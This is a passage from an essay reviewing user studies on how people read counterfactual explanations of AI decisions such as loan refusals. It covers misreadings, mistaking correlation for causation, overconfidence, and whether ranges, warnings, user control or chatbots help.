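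Some of the 39% may have answered correctly out of confusion. A participant who can't make sense of an explanation may well say that nothing follows from it, which is the right answer to the second statement. Xuan and colleagues checked whether unsure participants used "cannot infer" as a default and found that the least confident ones chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times). But this check compares participants with each other, so it doesn't rule out that the same people chose "cannot infer" more often for explanations they found hard. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature importance or the decision surface.

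Not all of the remaining 61% thought that BMI and glucose mattered most. Some answered "false", so they must have believed that some other feature mattered more. That belief also goes beyond the explanation, but it is a different mistake from thinking that BMI and glucose mattered most.

The 53% for the explicated statement is also hard to interpret, because neither version simply repeats the counterfactual. The sentence alone shows only that the two new values together would have been enough. A reader has to use the note about the smallest possible change to work out that a BMI of 29 by itself would not have been. The same goes for glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35, where the reader must also notice that these values lie between the person's real ones and the suggested ones. A participant who understood the sentence but skipped the note could reasonably have answered "cannot infer", which Xuan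 and colleagues would have counted as wrong. Another participant might have answered wrongly by mistaking 150 and 29 for the person's real values, and we can't tell from the answers which of the two happened.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* found that people understood the decision surface and feature importance explanations best, but were also most likely to read too much into these two. Participants who got the explicated statements right for all four explanations were no better than others at spotting what was unspecified.

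Xuan and colleagues also report that people who misread explanations were overconfident. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For feature importance and model architecture, those who wrongly judged the unspecified statement true or false were significantly more confident than those who saw that it could not be inferred. For counterfactuals and the decision surface, the difference was not significant, so the study doesn't show that people who misread counterfactuals are more confident than people who don't. There is also no sign that they are less confident, so they may not feel enough doubt to check their reading.

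This evidence comes from one pair of statements per explanation, in one medical setting, with crowd workers who had nothing at stake. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the statements may also have differed in difficulty. Their result still fits the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, in which most of the laypeople made the same inference.

### From the model to the world

Readers can also mistake a statement about the model for one about causes in the world, even if they know exactly which values are hypothetical.

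Tešić and Hahn tested this in two experiments with 364 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants imagined that their friend Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked them for advice. They considered nine factors. The researchers chose some that plausibly raise pay (an advanced degree, working in the private or public sector), some that seem irrelevant to it (a smart watch, an office plant), and some that are more likely to result from higher pay than to cause it (expensive clothes, a rented penthouse).

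In the first experiment, 30 of the 93 participants were told nothing about AI. Another 31 read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual explanation for every factor. For the plant, they read that the system would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more if Tom had owned one.

Everyone then answered the same questions on scales from 0 to 100. The expectation question was whether people with an office plant, for example, would also have higher salaries. The action question was whether they would recommend that Tom get one "with the hope of increasing his salary". Someone can sensibly answer high on the first and low on the second, because people who rent penthouses, for instance, tend to earn a lot, but renting one doesn't raise their salary.

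Just knowing that the system used the factors raised people's expectations, and the explanations did not raise them significantly further (p = .36). Recommendations were about the same with the prediction as without any AI (p = .74), but significantly higher with the explanations than in either other group. The explanations therefore seem to have changed what people believed about causes. If they had only convinced people that plants and penthouses are good predictors of salary, expectations should also have risen further.

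The explanations made no significant difference for the degree and the sector. Participants without explanations already gave these factors high scores, so the scores had little room to rise. The effect came from the other seven factors, including the smart watch and the plant, which people had not expected to go with higher pay. The overall effect was small, with the group people were in accounting for about 3% of the variation in the answers.

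### Why prediction does not show causation

A correct explanation of an accurate model can mislead in this way. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 employees earn at least £30,000, and that 50 of these rent a penthouse, compared with five of the others. Then 91% of the penthouse tenants are high earners, but only 48% of everyone else. A model whose only input is whether someone rents a penthouse would be most accurate if it predicted a high salary for every tenant and a low one for the rest. The counterfactual "if Tom had rented a penthouse, the model would have predicted a high salary" is true of this model. But in this example people rent penthouses because they earn a lot, so renting one won't change Tom's salary. It will only change the model's prediction from a low salary, which was correct, to a high one, which is wrong.

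A feature can also predict salary because both depend on something else. Office plants might go with higher pay if senior staff are more likely to have their own offices. Tešić and Hahn point out that a model may also give little or no weight to a real cause, because methods that keep a model simple can shrink or remove a feature's contribution. So readers can't tell whether a feature is a cause from whether it appears in the explanation.

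The explanation can still be useful to someone who wants a different decision from the model. If Tom's employer set salaries by the AI system's predictions, buying a plant would be good advice. In the experiment, Tom's pay did not depend on the prediction, so he had no reason to buy a plant to change it.

### How far a warning helps

In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn gave half of the 271 participants a note. Those who also saw explanations read that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were about these correlations too. Those who saw no explanations read shorter versions. The note had its own page, and participants saw a reminder before they answered the questions.

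Without the note, explanations again raised recommendations above those of people who saw only the prediction. With the note, recommendations were significantly lower (p = .01) and no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction (p = .63). The reduction appeared for almost all factors. The note made no significant difference in the groups without explanations, so it did not simply make everyone more cautious about giving advice.

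The warning removed what the explanations had added, but not the influence of knowing that an AI system used the factor. This time, people who saw only the prediction gave higher recommendations than people who had heard nothing about AI. People who read both the explanations and the warning also gave significantly higher recommendations than those who had heard nothing about AI.

The story may have encouraged the causal reading. In it, the participant found the AI system while looking for ways to help Tom, and so had some reason to take the sentence about office plants as advice. The note made it fairly plain which answer the researchers considered a mistake. Both effects might be weaker in a bank's letter, because the customer has not asked how to become a better borrower and may not read a note in small print.

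The explanations were also invented, not produced by a real model, and few real models have nine factors, from a master's degree to a plant, that can each reverse the prediction alone. Tešić and Hahn offer two ideas that they did not test. They expect the effect to be at least as large in areas that people know less about, since weak beliefs are easier to shift. They also suggest that explanations with several changed features might mislead people less, because earlier research has found that simple explanations influence beliefs more.

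### Feeling that one understands

Even a reader who avoids both mistakes may overestimate how well they understand the model. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* defines it as the belief that one can explain something in more depth than one actually can, and gives the example of people who are surprised to find that they can't explain how a toilet works.

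Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they had people rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, perhaps because it is easier to tell whether you know a country's capital than whether you know how a lock works.

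Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted this procedure to AI explanations, though not counterfactual ones. Their participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a random forest's estimate of the risk of default. Coloured shading showed each feature's SHAP value, which is how far it pushed the estimate up or down. Participants repeatedly rated how well they understood the model, from 1 to 7. Between ratings, they wrote down how they thought it worked, predicted its output for eight questions, and saw their results.

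| Average rating of own understanding | 107 people working alone | 40 people with a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing explanations | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made people feel that they understood the model better, but most participants in both groups later rated their understanding lower. The lower ratings were justified, since participants got fewer than three of the eight predictions right on average, and guessing would have given 1.86. Participants with a moderator lowered their ratings as soon as they had to put their understanding into words, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had done. Those working alone did not lower theirs significantly until they saw their results. The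 moderated group is better evidence for the illusion, because almost anyone will think less of their understanding after learning that they failed a test.

No one seems to have completed such a test with counterfactual explanations. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people's ratings of explanations did not match their performance. Warren and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with "because" sentences but predicted the app's verdicts no better. They point out that people tend to overestimate their understanding of complex mechanisms, so their ratings may not show how much an explanation has taught them. *ACTER* cites earlier work in which counterfactuals increased false confidence compared with explanations that people could not act on.

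In the version of the alien-feeding game that compared close with plausible counterfactuals, Kuhl and colleagues asked players whether the feedback was understandable, and close to 90% of the answers were favourable. Yet they concede that players may not have learned enough to tell relevant plants from irrelevant ones. This suggests an illusion of depth but doesn't establish one, because a player can truthfully report that "your result would have been better with these leaves" is a clear sentence without claiming to know what makes aliens thrive. To establish an illusion, researchers would have to ask players how well they understand the *rule*, have them explain it, and ask again.

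A 2026 conference abstract proposes a broadly similar experiment. The researchers plan to give people either feature-importance or counterfactual explanations of an AI system's recommendations, and to measure the illusion as the gap between how well people think they understand the system and how well they actually understand it. They predict a larger gap with counterfactuals because they consider counterfactuals simpler and more intuitive. They also predict a smaller gap among experts.

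Xuan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this prediction. Their participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and less detailed than any of the other three explanations. People who think an explanation lacks detail may be less inclined to think it has taught them how a model works. The comparison is imperfect because the bar charts in that study described the whole model, while the planned experiment covers methods such as SHAP that usually explain single outputs.

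The loan models suggest a good test question. After reading "24 months", participants could say how well they understand the bank's model and then whether it would approve 36 months for someone who earns 45. Only the first bank would approve this loan, so anyone who gives a firm answer is claiming to know more than the explanation contains. A second explanation, such as "an income of 45 instead of 30", would be enough for a reader who knew that the model was a weighted sum of two features, because two points determine a straight line. A weighted sum of 20 features would require 20 suitable explanations. Swann's refusal came from a random forest, which is not a weighted sum, and even Bove's 23 cards could not have fully determined that model.

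## Which wording, display and training help readers?

Better wording and displays can only help people who look at them for long enough. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that many participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to what the researchers had assumed.

Participants in an online study predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They chose an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion and then chose again. The suggestions were right for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the suggestions. The other three groups also saw how much each feature influenced the suggestion, shown to one group as coloured highlights in the student's data, to another as a bar chart and to the third as written text. The analysis covers 283 people.

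One of the explanations shown to the text and bar-chart groups contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, as an attention check. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The 87% figure probably overstates how little people read. The hidden instruction appeared with the easiest student, for whom everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI system agreed. Some participants may also have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

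Still, people read selectively, taking about half as long over their second choice when the system agreed with their first. They spent about four times as long with a text explanation as with none, but this did not make them good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Among text readers with no experience of AI, 77% switched to the system's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and 73% switched when it was wrong and they were right.

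Haste may do more harm with counterfactuals, which Spillner and colleagues did not test. Glancing at a feature-importance chart gives a reader an incomplete impression, but glancing at a counterfactual may give a false one, because readers notice "24 months" and "approved" more easily than "if". A loan officer who already intends to refuse an application has little reason to read slowly after seeing that the model refused it too.

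### Ranges, tables and number lines

A counterfactual explanation can give one value or a range, and can present it in a sentence, a table or a picture. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared these options with 252 online participants in the US. The participants imagined that a random forest had refused them a loan based on their income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the repayment period.

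About half of the participants saw single values, such as an income of $854. The others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013, and the explainer guaranteed approval for any application with all four values inside their ranges. Within each group, some participants saw this information in a table, some in sentences and some on number lines.

Participants then answered 12 questions with the explanations in front of them. They picked the change most likely to get an application approved, predicted the decision on a new application, and judged which feature of an approved application, if changed slightly, was most likely to lead to rejection. People shown ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for people shown single values. Single values helped very little, since guessing throughout would average about 4.3, assuming that "somewhat likely" and "very likely" both counted as correct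 when they were in the right direction.

The participants' comments suggest why. Of the 125 people shown single values, 45 said they judged whether an application was close to those values, which is unreliable because a nearby application can still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Of the 127 people shown ranges, 59 said they checked whether the application's values fell inside them.

Part of the difference comes from the questions, some of which people who saw only single values had to guess at, because a single value doesn't show how far a feature can change before the model rejects the application. The result is therefore weaker evidence that ranges are easier to read, though applicants also need to know how far a feature can change. Röber and colleagues found that ranges did not help people predict house prices once the explanations were removed, so the benefit may depend on having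 the range in view.

Ranges also raised satisfaction, trust and people's ratings of their own understanding. VanNostrand and colleagues report that people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. But the analysis pooled all participants, and ranges had raised both measures, so this does not show that individuals can judge their own understanding well.

Whether people saw a table, sentences or number lines made no difference to their objective understanding. The data were about 22 times as likely if the format had no effect as if it had one. But people who saw number lines finished the questions in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for those who saw sentences, a difference of about 11 seconds per question.

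All three formats showed the actual values in red and the changed ones in blue, so the experiment did not test displays that leave out the actual values. It also did not measure whether people recognised the changed values as counterfactual. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the tool shows "changes you could make", and when they asked participants to find the applicant's real income, they pointed them to the part of the screen that contained it. Asking again at the end without pointing would have tested recognition.

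Many participants understood the suggested changes but could not see why they made sense. Some explanations implied that the applicant should earn less and borrow more, and 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the explanation gave the values it did. One wrote that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". Changing the format will not solve this, because the model itself was odd. Readers who know that the explanation describes a model can at least suspect that the model is faulty, like the participant who suspected it of favouring "predatory" lending.

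### Letting users shape the examples

Some designers let users control the explainer, for example by choosing which features it must not change. Interactive versions often also give users more information, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the control itself. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, therefore let all 64 participants request as many counterfactuals as they liked.

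The participants were students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe. They had 30 minutes to work out how a model used five features labelled only A to E. One group had an explainer with fixed settings, and another had one whose settings changed at random with each request. The third group used sliders to make a feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

| Average score | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
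|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Own rating of understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Objective understanding and satisfaction did not differ significantly between people with sliders and people with fixed settings. Those with sliders explored more but found the task more frustrating and demanding, and they rated their own understanding significantly lower. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people with fixed settings overestimated their understanding. But participants rated how well they understood "the application's algorithm", which those with sliders may have taken to mean the explainer they were struggling to control.

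A small benefit could have gone unnoticed because each group had only about 21 people. All groups also did fairly well, which left limited room for improvement.

Before the task, participants worked through a tutorial and answered a few questions, including one on the definition of a counterfactual. The researchers excluded the six people who got any wrong, so the results include only people who passed. Knowing the definition of a counterfactual is related to recognising one, but the questions also covered how the application worked, so we can't tell how many of the six had misunderstood counterfactuals.

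In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results for UFCE, an explainer that looks for counterfactuals within limits set by the user. They used a version of the alien-feeding game in which players put together a healthy diet on a limited budget. After a failed attempt, players in two of the three groups could press a help button for a suggestion, which came from UFCE in one group and DiCE in the other. The third group had no help. The analysis covered 70 of the 101 participants (20 with UFCE, 26 with DiCE and 24 without help).

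Both groups that got suggestions scored higher in the game than the group without them, and were better at naming the plants that mattered. The UFCE group scored higher than the DiCE group but was no better at naming the plants. As in the earlier versions of the game, a player can do well by following suggestions without learning the rule.

According to the abstract, UFCE led to better satisfaction and trust, but the survey gives this little support. Trust in the system's predictions was about the same in all three groups. UFCE and DiCE differed significantly on four of the 16 survey questions on which the researchers compared them, but not on the one that asked directly whether the suggestions were satisfying. None of the four differences would remain significant after a standard correction for 16 comparisons. The researchers also excluded 10 of 36 people from the DiCE group but only 3 of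 23 from the UFCE group.

DiCE also searched within limits that the players had set, so the experiment compares two explainers that use feedback and can't show whether feedback itself helps. It didn't measure whether players recognised the suggestions as counterfactual either. Few could have mistaken them for a record of what they had already done, because they saw them by pressing a help button.

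### A chatbot as a guide

In *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025), a chatbot guided people through counterfactuals from DiCE. The 34 participants played patients whom a model had rated at high risk of heart disease. DiCE could vary only factors that patients can change themselves. A large language model turned DiCE's counterfactuals into step-by-step advice, checked whether the advice was practical, and answered questions.

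With the chatbot's help, 28 of the 34 participants found the main reason for a risk score, 32 found ways to lower it, and 30 worked out the effect of a particular change. The 20 people who had used chatbots before did about 19% better than the 14 who had not. They were also more likely to check the advice against the charts on the screen (65% compared with 29%). The less experienced group rarely asked detailed follow-up questions, but trusted the chatbot about as much as the experienced group did.

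The study had no group without the chatbot, so we don't know how many people would have succeeded with the charts alone. The researchers measured task success and participants' own ratings of understanding and trust, but not whether participants recognised the explanations as counterfactual.

The chatbot may even have made it harder for patients to tell which parts of its advice described the predictive model and which described their heart. A counterfactual from DiCE shows only what would have lowered the predictive model's estimate. The language model added medical reasons and practical steps, which may well have been sound. One participant praised the chatbot for "steps that you can actually take to help improve your heart's condition".

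### Which remedies have support?

The table sorts the remedies by the evidence for them. "Helpful" means that researchers found a benefit on the measure in the last column. That measure was never whether readers recognised an explanation as counterfactual.

| Support | Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Ranges instead of single values | VanNostrand and colleagues | Better objective understanding |
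| Helpful | Several examples instead of one | Bove | Better scores, possibly because of the questions |
| Helpful | A warning that correlation is not causation | Tešić and Hahn | Fewer unfounded recommendations |
| Helpful, but not tested with counterfactuals | A stated limit with a further explanation | Xuan and colleagues | Better at noticing unsupported conclusions |
| No effect found | Choice of table, sentences or number lines | VanNostrand and colleagues | Same understanding, but number lines were faster than sentences |
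| No effect found | User control over the explainer | Kölmel and colleagues | Same understanding, more frustration |
| No effect found | Comparison aids, including the actual values | Bove | Same understanding |
| Not sufficient | Fuller training | Yacoby and colleagues | Judges still misread the display |
| Only proposed | Full "had ... would have" sentences | – | – |
| Only proposed | A label that nothing in the case has changed | – | – |

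The case for writing counterfactuals as full sentences comes from psychological research on everyday language. No one seems to have tested whether the same verb forms also help people recognise a counterfactual about an AI decision. VanNostrand and colleagues found that sentences did no better than a table, but their participants already knew that the changes were hypothetical.

Much the same is true of showing actual and changed values side by side. Liedeker and colleagues used such a table, with the changes highlighted, but did not compare it with anything else. Bove's participants did no better when the cards also showed the actual values, though they too knew what the cards contained. The judges were given both values and still misread the changes, so this display is not enough by itself. But it lets a careful reader notice a mistake, which "24 months: approved" does not.

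A label such as "nothing in this case has changed" addresses the judges' mistake most directly. The judges made that mistake despite a general notice above the boxes, so the label probably belongs next to each example. However, it may lead readers to ignore the explanations, as the judges did once they were corrected. A bank that wants its staff to question the model would also have to tell them what the example is for. It might ask them, for instance, to take a second look at any refusal that a slightly shorter loan would have reversed.

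The best evidence that stating an explanation's limits helps readers comes from *Explanation Navigator*. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that detects when someone wants to know more than an explanation can support. It tells them why the conclusion doesn't follow and offers an explanation that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to spot unsupported conclusions. The study covered feature importance and curves that show how one person's prediction changes with a single feature.

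In the earlier interviews with nine people, further explanations from a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot did not reliably correct misreadings. This suggests that people also need to be told when their first conclusion doesn't follow. It is less clear whether a fixed sentence under a counterfactual would work as well as a chatbot that responds to the reader's own question.

Training is harder to assess because researchers usually give everyone the same introduction. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) notes that some researchers added tutorials after finding that explanations alone did not help people understand a model well enough. *From Facts to Foils* explained the difference between causal and counterfactual explanations only after people had ranked them all. It could therefore have tested how untrained readers interpret counterfactuals,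 but it did not.

The judges misread the display soon after their training, which is a reason to put reminders in the display rather than rely on a course that staff took months ago.

### One explanation, rewritten

Suppose a loan officer opens the file of the applicant who earns £30,000 and asked for 36 months. The bank uses the first of the loan models described earlier. The weak version of the explanation is:

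> 24 months: approved

An improved version could read as follows. The right-hand column gives the evidence for each change.

| Improved version | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The applicant asked for 36 months and earns £30,000. Nothing in the application has changed. | The label is only proposed. Adding the actual values had no effect in Bove's test. |
| If the applicant had asked for 12 to 24 months instead of 36, the model would have approved the loan. | Ranges improved objective understanding. The verb forms have support only from everyday sentences. |
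| If the applicant had earned £45,000 or more instead of £30,000, the model would have approved the 36-month loan. | Several examples led to better scores than one. |
| These examples describe the model. They do not show that either change would make the applicant more likely to repay. | A longer warning of this kind reduced unfounded recommendations. |
| By themselves, they do not show which feature matters more to the model. | Stated limits helped with other explanations, as part of a chatbot. |

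The range assumes that the bank's shortest loan is 12 months. The range is correct for this model because the score always rises as the loan gets shorter. A random forest could approve loans of 12 and 24 months but reject one of 18 months, so the explainer would have to check the whole range before the bank printed it.

The improved version is much longer, and many people will not read all of it, so the first line matters most. An officer who stops there will still know what the applicant asked for. The first line also lets applicants who receive the explanation see at once if the bank has recorded the wrong income, instead of having to work it out from the example.
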